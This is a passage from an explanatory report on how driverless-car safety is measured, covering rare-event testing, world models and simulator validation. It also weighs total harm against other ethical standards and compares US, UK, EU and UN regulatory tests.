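96 × (1/10,000) / 960,000 = 1 crash per 100 million miles

The answer is the same, for one ten-thousandth of the driving.

Real roads may also contain a danger that the traffic model lacks. Suppose a car comes upon a toppled crane once every 100 million miles and always crashes. The true rate is then two crashes per 100 million miles, but the simulation still gives one. Running more tests only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Adding a crane to the tests by hand doesn't help either, because its probability P in the traffic model is zero. Its weight is therefore zero, and even a crash adds nothing to the estimate. In general,

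true crash rate = rate from situations in the traffic model + rate from situations outside it

Importance sampling estimates only the first term. To include the crane, someone has to think of it, add it to the traffic model and estimate how often it occurs.

A tester can also miss a danger that is in the model by concentrating on the wrong events. Suppose the danger occurs once per 100 million miles in ordinary traffic but only once per billion miles in the tests. A million miles of testing would have a 0.1% chance of including it, so nearly every such test would underestimate the crash rate, and the tester could not tell from the results.

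### Test environments that learn where the danger is

Early uses of importance sampling dealt with short scenes, such as one car changing lanes in front of another. On a busy street, it is hard to choose which vehicle should do what, and when, to test the automated car most efficiently. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make that choice.

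The simulated vehicles around the car normally behave like human drivers in recorded traffic. At certain moments, the network raises the chance that one of them will do something dangerous. It learns by trial and error, with a reward that is higher when the crash-rate estimate varies less. To get around the rarity problem that Liu and Feng described, the researchers removed uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest together, which is why they call the method "dense." In one experiment, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

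On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests of 400 meters each, or about 47 million miles, to measure the crash rate to within 30%. The new environment needed 91,000 tests, or about 23,000 miles, which is 2,100 times fewer. Across all experiments, the reduction ranged from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the new environment, so the saving on the highway could have been ten times larger if every crash had been weighted equally. Because the weights varied, the estimate needed about 290 simulated crashes instead of about 30.

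Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in their simulation of ordinary traffic. The estimates can still be wrong about real traffic if that simulation is wrong.

The University of Michigan group behind this work has since developed it into a proposal for independent safety tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) set out the idea, and Liu, Wang and colleagues published a two-part version under the same title in October 2026. Part I describes the method, which combines an exam on known scenarios with an open-ended drive through simulated traffic. Part II reports the results of testing Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system.

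In the open-ended test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. It crashed an estimated 3 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million. The simulated crashes include contacts at under 5 mph and the human figure comes from official crash data, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though no plausible correction would make Autoware look safe.

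The laps also revealed faults that nobody had designed a test to find. At a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another car edged in at one particular position and the software tried to plan a new path. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. At an intersection, Autoware stopped on a green light for a crossing car because its predictions did not account for the other driver's red light.

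An open-ended simulation can reveal combinations nobody has thought of, but only of things the traffic model already contains. The Autoware tests also could not reveal a failure to recognize a strange object, because the researchers gave the software the exact position of everything around it instead of making it rely on its sensors.

### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory uses common events to estimate the probability of rarer, more extreme ones. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. Traffic researchers can measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of three seconds is comfortable, half a second is a near miss, and zero is a crash.

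The researcher first chooses a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and counts every smaller gap as a near miss. The next step is to fit a curve to how far the gaps fall below the threshold. For a high enough threshold, the theory says that a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution fits the tail of most common distributions. Extending the curve to a gap of zero gives

probability that a near miss is a crash = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

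Here σ describes how spread out the near misses are, and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). Multiplying the result by the number of near misses per mile gives a crash rate.

The answer is very sensitive to ξ. For a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.3 seconds, it changes as follows:

| ξ | Share of near misses that are crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None |
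| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily be consistent with every row, including the first, in which a crash is impossible.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, tried this kind of extrapolation on right-angle collisions between human drivers at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash records. But the method was still rough, since the estimate was within the range implied by past crash counts at only seven of the 12 intersections.

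Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when drivers misjudge gaps, since a slightly worse misjudgment causes a collision. It is less plausible for a robotaxi that nearly always sees pedestrians and leaves them plenty of room, but fails to detect one in ten million encounters. Measuring the gaps it leaves in other encounters would not reveal that failure. The method would also miss Waymo's illegal passes of school buses whenever no child was crossing, because there would be no gap to measure.

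Engineers therefore cannot discover a new kind of scenario from the fitted curve, but they can discover one from a single strange near miss if they investigate what happened instead of recording only the gap.

### Scenario catalogues and coverage

A scenario catalogue is a list of situations that a system has to handle. Liu and colleagues' exam has 14 entries, such as responding to a car that cuts in. They describe each cut-in by the distance between the cars and their difference in speed. They took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and ranked the possible combinations of distance and speed difference by how hard the automated car would have to brake. For their tests, they sampled most heavily from combinations that were difficult but that a human driver could handle.

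Autoware passed 6 of the 14 entries, with any collision counting as a failure of that entry. It crashed in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the cut-in test had only 36 cases. If those cases were a random sample, passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 8%, at 95% confidence. On the real test track, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) passed all ten of its cases, which by the same reasoning rules out only failure rates above 26%.

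Coverage measures show how much of the possible range a catalogue includes. Liu and colleagues report that their 14 entries represent crash types that account for 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county. But each crash type covers many situations. Someone lying in the road and a child running out from behind a van could both lead to a "pedestrian" crash, and a catalogue could cover that type without including either situation.

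More detailed measures count combinations of features. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, which is too many to test on a track, so testers can instead make sure that every combination of values for any two features occurs in at least one test. Eight well-chosen tests are enough, so a catalogue could have 100% "pairwise coverage" with eight of the million combinations. It could easily miss Koopman's construction worker, who becomes a problem only when a person, a stop sign and a loose pole occur together. The score also doesn't fall when a feature is missing from the list.

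Waymo's catalogue has thousands of scenarios taken from human crashes, recorded driving and the company's own tests. Engineers also vary the details of these scenarios. The catalogue is one of several kinds of evidence Waymo uses to judge whether its cars are ready. A catalogue like this can grow after every surprise, but it can include only scenarios based on events that someone has already experienced or imagined.

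Known scenarios are still worth testing. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. Most crashes are minor, however, so this finding may not apply to fatal ones.

### Generated worlds

Several developers, including Waymo, now have driving world models, which are generative AI systems that take a camera image and a planned path and produce video of what might happen next. Nobody has to design each scene by hand, so in principle a world model could produce situations that no engineer has imagined.

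World models usually learn from ordinary driving, in which even dangerous moments nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how this affects their predictions. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and gave each model an image from half a second before the impact, along with the path the camera car took. Of two existing models, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of cases and GEM in only 12%. In the other videos, the camera car slowed down despite the path the model had been given, the other vehicle sped away or vanished, or the gap never closed.

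The researchers then trained a new model on both ordinary driving and crash videos, and it generated a collision in 86% of the cases. They also used the models to choose between braking and driving on as a dummy pedestrian crossed in front of a real van. The new model led to braking at all 30 decision points, compared with 9 for Vista.

The improvement came with more false collisions. The new model generated them in 8% of ordinary clips from the same collection of dashcam videos, compared with 2% for the older models. On a standard set of routine driving clips, no model exceeded 1%. But each clip lasts only a few seconds, so even a 1% error rate would mean a false crash every few miles. These models may be useful for comparing possible actions or finding weaknesses, but they are far from accurate enough to estimate a crash rate.

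A crash in a generated scene is not always the driving software's fault. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts hazards into recorded scenes to test whether driving models react. With half a second of warning, even emergency braking could not prevent a collision in 22% of cases in one of its data sets and 28% in the other. Leaving these cases out barely changed the results, but a test that doesn't check for them could count unavoidable collisions as software failures.

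World models have the best chance of producing a scenario nobody has thought of. But nobody would know how often that scenario happens on real roads, so it could not be weighted in a crash rate. An engineer would also have to work out whether the car had a real weakness or the generated video was unrealistic.

### Checking simulators against the road

Liu and colleagues checked their traffic simulator by filling it with simulated human drivers. These drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data, and a similar mix of crash types. The simulator matches ordinary crashes well, but this check is little help with rare ones. A hazard responsible for one crash in a thousand would change the total by 0.1%, far less than the 2% difference between the simulated and real rates. The check also doesn't show whether people drive differently around robotaxis.

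Sensors are harder to simulate. Scanlon and colleagues say Waymo tests its simulated sensors against recordings from real ones, but the Chandler study reproduced only the sensors' average performance. A rare failure to detect something could therefore happen on the road without appearing in the replays. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their method.

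Waymo's driving record now allows a rough check on the Chandler replays. The replay figures below combine initiators and responders, and the road figures are Waymo's reported reductions in injury crashes through June 2026.

| Crash type | Crashes avoided in the replays | Reduction on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 (100%) | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 (100%) | 97% |
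| Cyclist | 4 of 4 (100%) | 86% |
| Front to rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% |

Waymo's cars did much worse at preventing front-to-rear crashes than other types of crash, as the replays predicted. The close agreement in the percentages is partly luck, since most of the replay counts are tiny. The replays also used fatal crashes and 2021 software, while the road figures cover all injury crashes and many later software versions.

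The agreement covers only familiar kinds of crash. The Chandler replays did not reveal that Waymo's cars would later drive into closed freeway lanes or past stopped school buses, because the replays tested the software only in situations where human drivers had already failed.

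## Whether lower total harm is the right standard

Suppose everyone agreed that a driverless fleet kills and injures fewer people than the human drivers it replaces. Whether the fleet should be on the road would still be an ethical question. The usual case for allowing it has three premises:

1. A death or injury is equally bad whoever or whatever causes it.
2. The fleet causes less total harm than the human driving it replaces.
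3. While the fleet waits for permission, people die in crashes it would have prevented.

The conclusion is that deployment should go ahead. On this view, positive risk balance is all that society should ask for.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, trace the term to a 2017 German government ethics commission. The commission wrote that licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving. This makes lower total harm a necessary condition, whereas in the argument above it is a sufficient one. Koopman and Widen accept that it is necessary but deny that it is sufficient.

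American state highway safety officials came close to the stronger view in July 2026, after IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads the officials' association, said that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard." He wanted people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by a viral video or an isolated incident. But he also said that officials need a way to spot emerging safety problems. Injury totals are bad at revealing those problems.

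### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) quantifies the third premise. It compares selling driverless cars to the public once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Users of the model, which RAND describes in a separate report, supply assumptions about how fast the cars will improve and how quickly people will adopt them. The model then calculates how many people would die each year with and without the cars.

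The researchers examined 500 scenarios, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
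| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the early policy saved more lives than waiting under nearly all the conditions tested over 15 years, and under all of them over 30 years. Waiting made little difference in the best case and led to more than half a million additional deaths in the worst.

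In a simple reconstruction of the two scenarios, early deployment saves more lives mainly because very safe cars become common sooner. The reconstruction assumes that human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, and that the cars' safety and share of miles both increase linearly. Early deployment then saves about 850,000 lives and late deployment about 450,000, which is close to RAND's ratio. Only 7% of the lives saved by early deployment are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving.

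The result therefore depends on how long people would have to wait for the safer cars. Suppose developers could have made cars 90% safer by 2025 without selling any before then, and buyers had then adopted them as quickly as in the late scenario. The same calculation gives about 880,000 lives saved, slightly more than early deployment would save. Kalra and Groves expect a much longer wait because they think the cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers.

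The choice they modeled no longer applies to Waymo, at least for injuries, because its 82% reduction in injury crashes exceeds the 75% they treated as a strict requirement. Nobody has an equally reliable figure for deaths. The dispute about Waymo is mostly about whether the fleet must also meet other conditions.

Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry, so self-driving cars should probably be more than slightly better than human drivers before they go on sale, though they need not be nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro and had worked on Google's cars, but said that this did not influence the research.

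RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out another drawback of a low bar. If regulators require only that a car be safer than the average driver, its maker may have little reason to make it any safer than that.

Some people might go further and accept cars that drive worse than humans at first, in the hope of saving more lives later. That would put today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. Koopman and Widen consider this ethically controversial, partly because nobody knows whether or when the benefit will arrive.

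### What a lower total can hide

The second premise compares the fleet with the human driving it replaces, so a system that makes driving more dangerous can still look like an improvement. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. If people drove the same cars by hand, they would crash even less. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, since the braking offsets the harm that the automation adds. They cite an estimate that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

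The age of the cars used for comparison doesn't seem to explain Waymo's results. In the insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. But differences in car age are a good reason to compare any fleet with the best available alternative as well as with the average car.

A lower total can also hide risk transfer, a change in who suffers the harm. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the number of pedestrian deaths. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so tripling that number would bring the total to about 22,600 deaths a year, far below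 today's figure of about 40,000. Passengers would be safer, but people who could not afford the robotaxis would face a greater risk of being killed as pedestrians.

A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls. Supporters of the total-harm standard can reply that every large change in transport helps some people more than others, and that a rule against making any group worse off would let one group block a change that makes everyone else safer.

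Waymo's dashboard shows no such transfer among the main groups outside the car. Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all far below the human rates, though the evidence on cyclists is limited. The dashboard does not give separate figures for smaller groups, such as road workers, wheelchair users and children getting off school buses.

Deaths in such a group are too rare to give a reliable rate. For a group that suffers 1% of road deaths, the 275 million death-free miles needed for the overall rate become 27.5 billion, or more than a century of driving at Waymo's current pace. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Even if the fleet is no worse for any of 20 groups, testing each at the usual 95% level gives a 64% chance that at least one will look worse.

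A rule against risk transfer therefore needs other evidence, such as tests of how well the sensors detect wheelchairs. The locations of incidents can also be informative. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the figure doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there.

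In an emergency, a self-driving car could deliberately shift risk from some people to others. Suppose a car is about to hit a tree, which would kill several passengers, and could swerve into a single pedestrian instead. If the goal is to minimize deaths, the car should swerve. Koopman and Widen propose a rule that would forbid this. Once harm is likely, the car may try to reduce it but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. They admit that this rule will sometimes lead to more deaths, and expect such cases to be a small fraction of crashes.

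### Good averages and bad driving

Koopman and Widen also argue that a low crash rate does not excuse negligence, which means driving with less care than an ordinarily prudent person would. They describe a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. Courts do not excuse a particular offense because of a driver's good record. Koopman and Widen add that even saving a thousand lives would not excuse a homicide.

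The objection is convincing about blame and compensation, but it doesn't settle whether the fleet should operate. A court can hold a company responsible for every death its cars cause by running red lights and still let it run a service that prevents many more deaths. The objection is stronger when the company could easily have prevented the negligent driving. The 90% reduction doesn't depend on the rolling stops, so it doesn't justify tolerating them.

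The opposite mistake is to count only the crashes for which the automated car was to blame. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that brakes oddly, so other drivers hit its cars from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The other driver is legally at fault every time, but the braking still hurts people. Koopman and Widen want an automated fleet to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it is to blame for and in crashes overall.

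Under a standard called absence of unreasonable risk, no remaining hazard may be unacceptable by society's norms, however low the overall crash rate is. If cars keep driving into roadworks and an affordable change would stop them, rarely hitting anyone elsewhere does not make that hazard acceptable.

Looking for specific faults is also not enough on its own, because it can miss a danger that only a comparison of total harm would reveal. Koopman asks what would happen if every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old. An investigator might find no specific fault to fix, yet the roads could be more dangerous than they are now.

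Koopman proposes setting a separate minimum for each concern and requiring a fleet to meet them all. The minimums cover total harm, defensive driving, risk transfer, known defects and traffic law, among other things. Exceeding one minimum cannot make up for missing another. Once a fleet meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to wait for perfection.

Setting a minimum safety standard for each group of road users avoids having to decide how many passengers' lives are worth one pedestrian's. But that comparison is still necessary if a fleet would save many lives overall and narrowly misses one minimum. Refusing to deploy it means accepting the deaths it would have prevented, so whoever sets the minimums makes a trade-off in advance.

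### Judging one crash at a time

The public may not use any of these standards. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it. If they think so, the company will not convince them that its cars are safe enough, however many other crashes those cars have prevented.

Koopman applies this test to the Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023, and finds five failures. The car sped up toward a person in a crosswalk, did not react when another car hit her, and braked too late, although it had time to stop. As far as Koopman could tell, neither the car nor its support staff called 911. Then the car drove on with her underneath. Koopman thinks a human driver might have done about as badly on most of the first four. He expects people to find the last failure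 unforgivable, because no reasonable human driver would have done it.

He then imagines a more extreme case, in which a fleet cuts annual deaths from 40,000 to 40, but the remaining deaths are all horrific and no human driver would have caused any of them. He concedes that the benefit might still justify such a fleet, but doubts that numbers alone would persuade the public.

It is plausible that people will judge self-driving fleets by whether a careful human would have avoided each crash, but as an ethical standard this test has a serious flaw. It ignores crashes that did not happen. Suppose a fleet kills ten people, all in crashes that a careful human would have avoided. It fails the test every time, whether human drivers would have killed 100 people over the same miles or only five. The result is therefore the same for a fleet that saves 90 lives and one that causes five more deaths than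 human drivers would. Hindsight makes the problem worse, since nearly any crash looks avoidable afterward.

Reacting to single crashes can also lead to deaths. If regulators suspended Waymo's whole fleet for four weeks, they would remove about 16 million miles of driving. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes, compared with 11 for Waymo, and about three serious ones, compared with probably none. These differences are upper estimates, because Waymo drives many of its miles without passengers and some passengers would take a bus instead. If human driving replaced only half the miles, there would be about 20 extra injury crashes instead of 50.

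A ban on the whole fleet is seldom the only option, though. California's November 2026 order, for example, covered only freeways. Examining a single crash is the best way to find the fault behind it, but one crash is a poor measure of the whole fleet.

### Consent and the comparison with drug trials

Unlike robotaxi passengers, pedestrians and other drivers do not choose to share the street with these vehicles. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported it. In a University of Texas at Austin survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI.

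Nobody asks pedestrians to approve each new human driver either, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would ban all cars. A more workable version of the objection is that self-driving cars may leave people who had no choice worse off. A pedestrian whose risk rises so that passengers can be safer has a much stronger complaint than one whose own risk falls, who has little to object to. Consent therefore matters most when the cars shift risk from some people to others, or when a company is testing cars not yet known to be safer.

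Both sides of the debate compare driverless cars to drugs in clinical trials. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, contrasts two such arguments from 2025. A neurosurgeon wrote in *The New York Times* that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached this point. A writer whose book *Driving Intelligence* is forthcoming argued that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries, and that a drug company could not defend itself by saying that cancer patients would have died anyway.

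A reader replied to Schneier's post that trials do work roughly like that. Patients die in many trials, and researchers stop when more die in the group taking the drug than in the control group. The reader is right that a death count means nothing without a comparison. The comparison strongly favors Waymo on injuries, but on deaths it is still too uncertain to justify stopping early.

The analogy to a drug trial also fails because patients agree to take part, while a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi did not. Researchers assign patients to groups at random and keep the drug the same throughout, whereas Waymo chose its cities and keeps changing its software. A closer parallel would be a treatment that affects bystanders and whose formula changes every few weeks. Doctors would want to keep monitoring it after a successful trial and to investigate unusual harms individually.

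### Deaths from unfamiliar failures

Under the first premise, a death caused by a drunk driver and one caused by a bizarre software error are equally bad. Many people react differently to the two. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) connects this to betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect people. In earlier experiments, people awarded larger damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though this nearly doubled the total chance of a bad outcome.

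It is hard to defend treating a death from an unfamiliar failure as worse in itself than a death in an ordinary crash, since the victim loses just as much. Anyone who gives it twice the weight must be willing to let nearly two people die in ordinary crashes to prevent one death from an unfamiliar failure.

A better reason to take such a death more seriously is that engineers can learn more from it. A drunk driver's crash reveals almost nothing about other drivers, but a strange software error may be present in thousands of cars and may be a sign of others that nobody has found. People also know roughly what human drivers do wrong and can protect themselves, for example by making eye contact before they cross. They can't protect themselves from a failure they have never heard of. These are reasons to investigate quickly and restrict the cars if necessary, but they become weaker once engineers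 have found the fault and shown that the fix works.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys consistently find that people want driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, only 11% of 1,745 people were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. Cars go on sale at that level of safety in Kalra and Groves's scenario.

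Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second study, with 896 people, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer.

People also demand more safety from self-driving cars than from human drivers. In the third study, which had 1,925 participants, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered participants' ratings of their own driving and the safety they demanded of human drivers, but had no clear effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars.

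Goodall reviews two other surveys. Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rates they would accept. Half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers, but only 0.028 from automated vehicles, a rate 86% lower. The researchers had told them that American roads were about four times as safe as they are, which may have made them stricter. Nees asked 504 people, recruited online, how safe a driverless car should be before it is allowed on public streets. The median participant wanted it to rank about nine percentage points above their own driving, and 81% considered themselves safer than the median driver.

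Taken literally, some of these demands are impossible to meet. Many people never crash in their lives, so a car that had to match the safest 1% of drivers might never be allowed a crash. As a more practical minimum, Goodall suggests matching a driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He estimates that such driving has 33% fewer crashes than average, based on a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers in their own cars. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is much larger, although Goodall's figure includes many minor bumps and may not apply to injury crashes.

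All of these answers are about hypothetical cars, and only 5% of American adults had ridden in a real driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). When YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 Americans to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, 78% preferred a human driver and 9% a driverless car.

Much of this resistance may come from doubt that driverless cars are safer, rather than from a different view of ethics. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 65% thought they would be safer riding in a car driven by an average person, and 7% thought they would be safer in a driverless car. Asked what would happen if driverless cars became widespread, 34% expected more deaths and injuries and 21% expected fewer. Someone who expects more deaths can oppose the cars and still believe that total harm is the right standard.

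Public opinion affects how many lives self-driving cars save, even though it cannot settle what is right. The cars save lives only if people ride in them, so Kalra and Groves's projections depend on adoption. Shariff and colleagues doubt that promising safety is the way to win people over, because every crash then looks like a broken promise.

### A fleet that endangers a few people

Suppose human drivers in a country kill 1,000 people a year, 10 of them road workers on the job. A driverless fleet that replaced those drivers would kill 200 people a year, 20 of them road workers. Total deaths would fall by 80%, but deaths among road workers would double.

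The problem would barely show in the total. If the fleet were no worse than human drivers around roadworks, it would kill 190 people, and the reduction would be 81% instead of 80%. While the fleet still drove only 1% of the country's miles, the fault would kill one extra road worker every ten years.

Road workers also benefit from the fleet when they are off duty. If there are 50,000 of them, about five a year now die on their own journeys, and the fleet would cut that to about one. Counting deaths at work as well, their total still rises from 15 to 21, so it would be false to tell them that they will gain more than they lose.

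| Standard | Verdict on the fleet | What its supporters must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total harm | Deploy now, and fix the fault as soon as possible | Ten more road workers die on the job each year until then |
| No group worse off | Wait until road workers are as safe as they are today | Up to 800 more people die for each year of waiting |
| Extra weight for deaths among road workers | Deploy, unless one such death counts for more than 81 others | Somebody has to choose the weight |
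| Crash by crash | Reject, if human drivers would have avoided the 20 deaths | The 800 deaths prevented count for nothing |
| No unreasonable risk | Reject, if a reasonable fix exists and the developer has not made it | "Reasonable" is a matter of judgment, and people may die while the developer makes the fix |

Keeping the fleet away from roadworks would save ten road workers a year, because human drivers would take over those miles. Nearly everyone would accept this restriction if it led to few other deaths. But the fleet also prevents 810 deaths a year among everyone else. If those prevented deaths are spread evenly over all miles, each 1% of driving that returns to human drivers leads to about eight more deaths. The restriction therefore saves lives overall only if it covers less than about 1.2% of the miles. If it covers more, it causes more deaths than it prevents, and its supporters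 have to defend it on grounds of fairness.

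## What laws and safety standards ask for

Governments' rules differ in which drivers they compare self-driving cars with, and in whether a good overall safety record can make up for handling one hazard badly. A fleet that prevents 800 deaths a year but kills ten extra road workers could therefore satisfy one government's rules and break another's.

| Test | Core requirement | Is a low total crash rate enough? | Status in December 2026 |
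|---|---|---|---|
| US defect law | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | No | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Perhaps, if it beats careful drivers | Passed, but needs further rules |
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Less harm than human driving, with no avoidable hazards left | No, but it is necessary | Advice, not law |
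| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No added risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario | No | In force, with a limit on numbers |
| UN regulation on automated driving | No unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful driver | No | Not yet in force |

### American defect law

The United States has no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a March 2026 analysis by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly test conventional features such as brakes and airbags.

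Federal defect law applies once the cars are on the road. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. The law covers defects that create an "unreasonable risk" of crashes or injuries. A federal appeals court held in 1977 that the law's purpose is to prevent injuries, so NHTSA doesn't have to wait for them before acting.

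According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA looks for a specific behavior or design fault that it can link to a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed that fault against the vehicle's overall risk. They give the example of a recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A low crash rate elsewhere would not have made that legal. But defect law is poorly suited to a fleet that drives slightly worse than people do in every situation and has no particular fault to fix.

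In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over driverless vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA spent the first half of the year working to ease regulations on manufacturers, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). In January, for example, it asked for comments on "vestigial" standards that may impose costs without improving safety.

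A federal framework could limit the states' powers, which matter most in California, where a company needs a permit and must certify that it has tested its cars and considers them safe. The state sets no crash rate that guarantees a permit. Since July 2026, California law has also let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Careful and competent drivers

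The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average driver. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles under which automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and British roads should be safer with them than without them. A vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the Act still needs secondary legislation and guidance.

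A fleet could therefore be safer than average and still fail this test. A fleet that is only 10% safer would fail, because Goodall's careful driver has an estimated 33% fewer crashes than average. Waymo's fleet would probably pass.

That comparison measures "careful and competent" by crash rate, but the phrase could also describe how a car should behave in each situation. A careful driver would not normally drive between the cones marking off a closed freeway lane, as Waymo's cars did. These incidents hardly affect a crash rate, but they would count heavily in a test of behavior. Whether a low crash rate is enough will largely depend on which interpretation the UK adopts.

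The United Nations rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and also to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A car that matches careful drivers overall could therefore still fail to meet the rules because of one unreasonable hazard.

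The rules leave manufacturers a lot of freedom in defining the reference driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance under which a manufacturer may use a model of that driver, a standard for the car's behavior, or both. The guidance does not rank these approaches, but the manufacturer must explain its choice. Two companies could therefore pass by comparison with different reference drivers. Sidley adds that the draft set no numerical performance requirements.

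The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to the regulation. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

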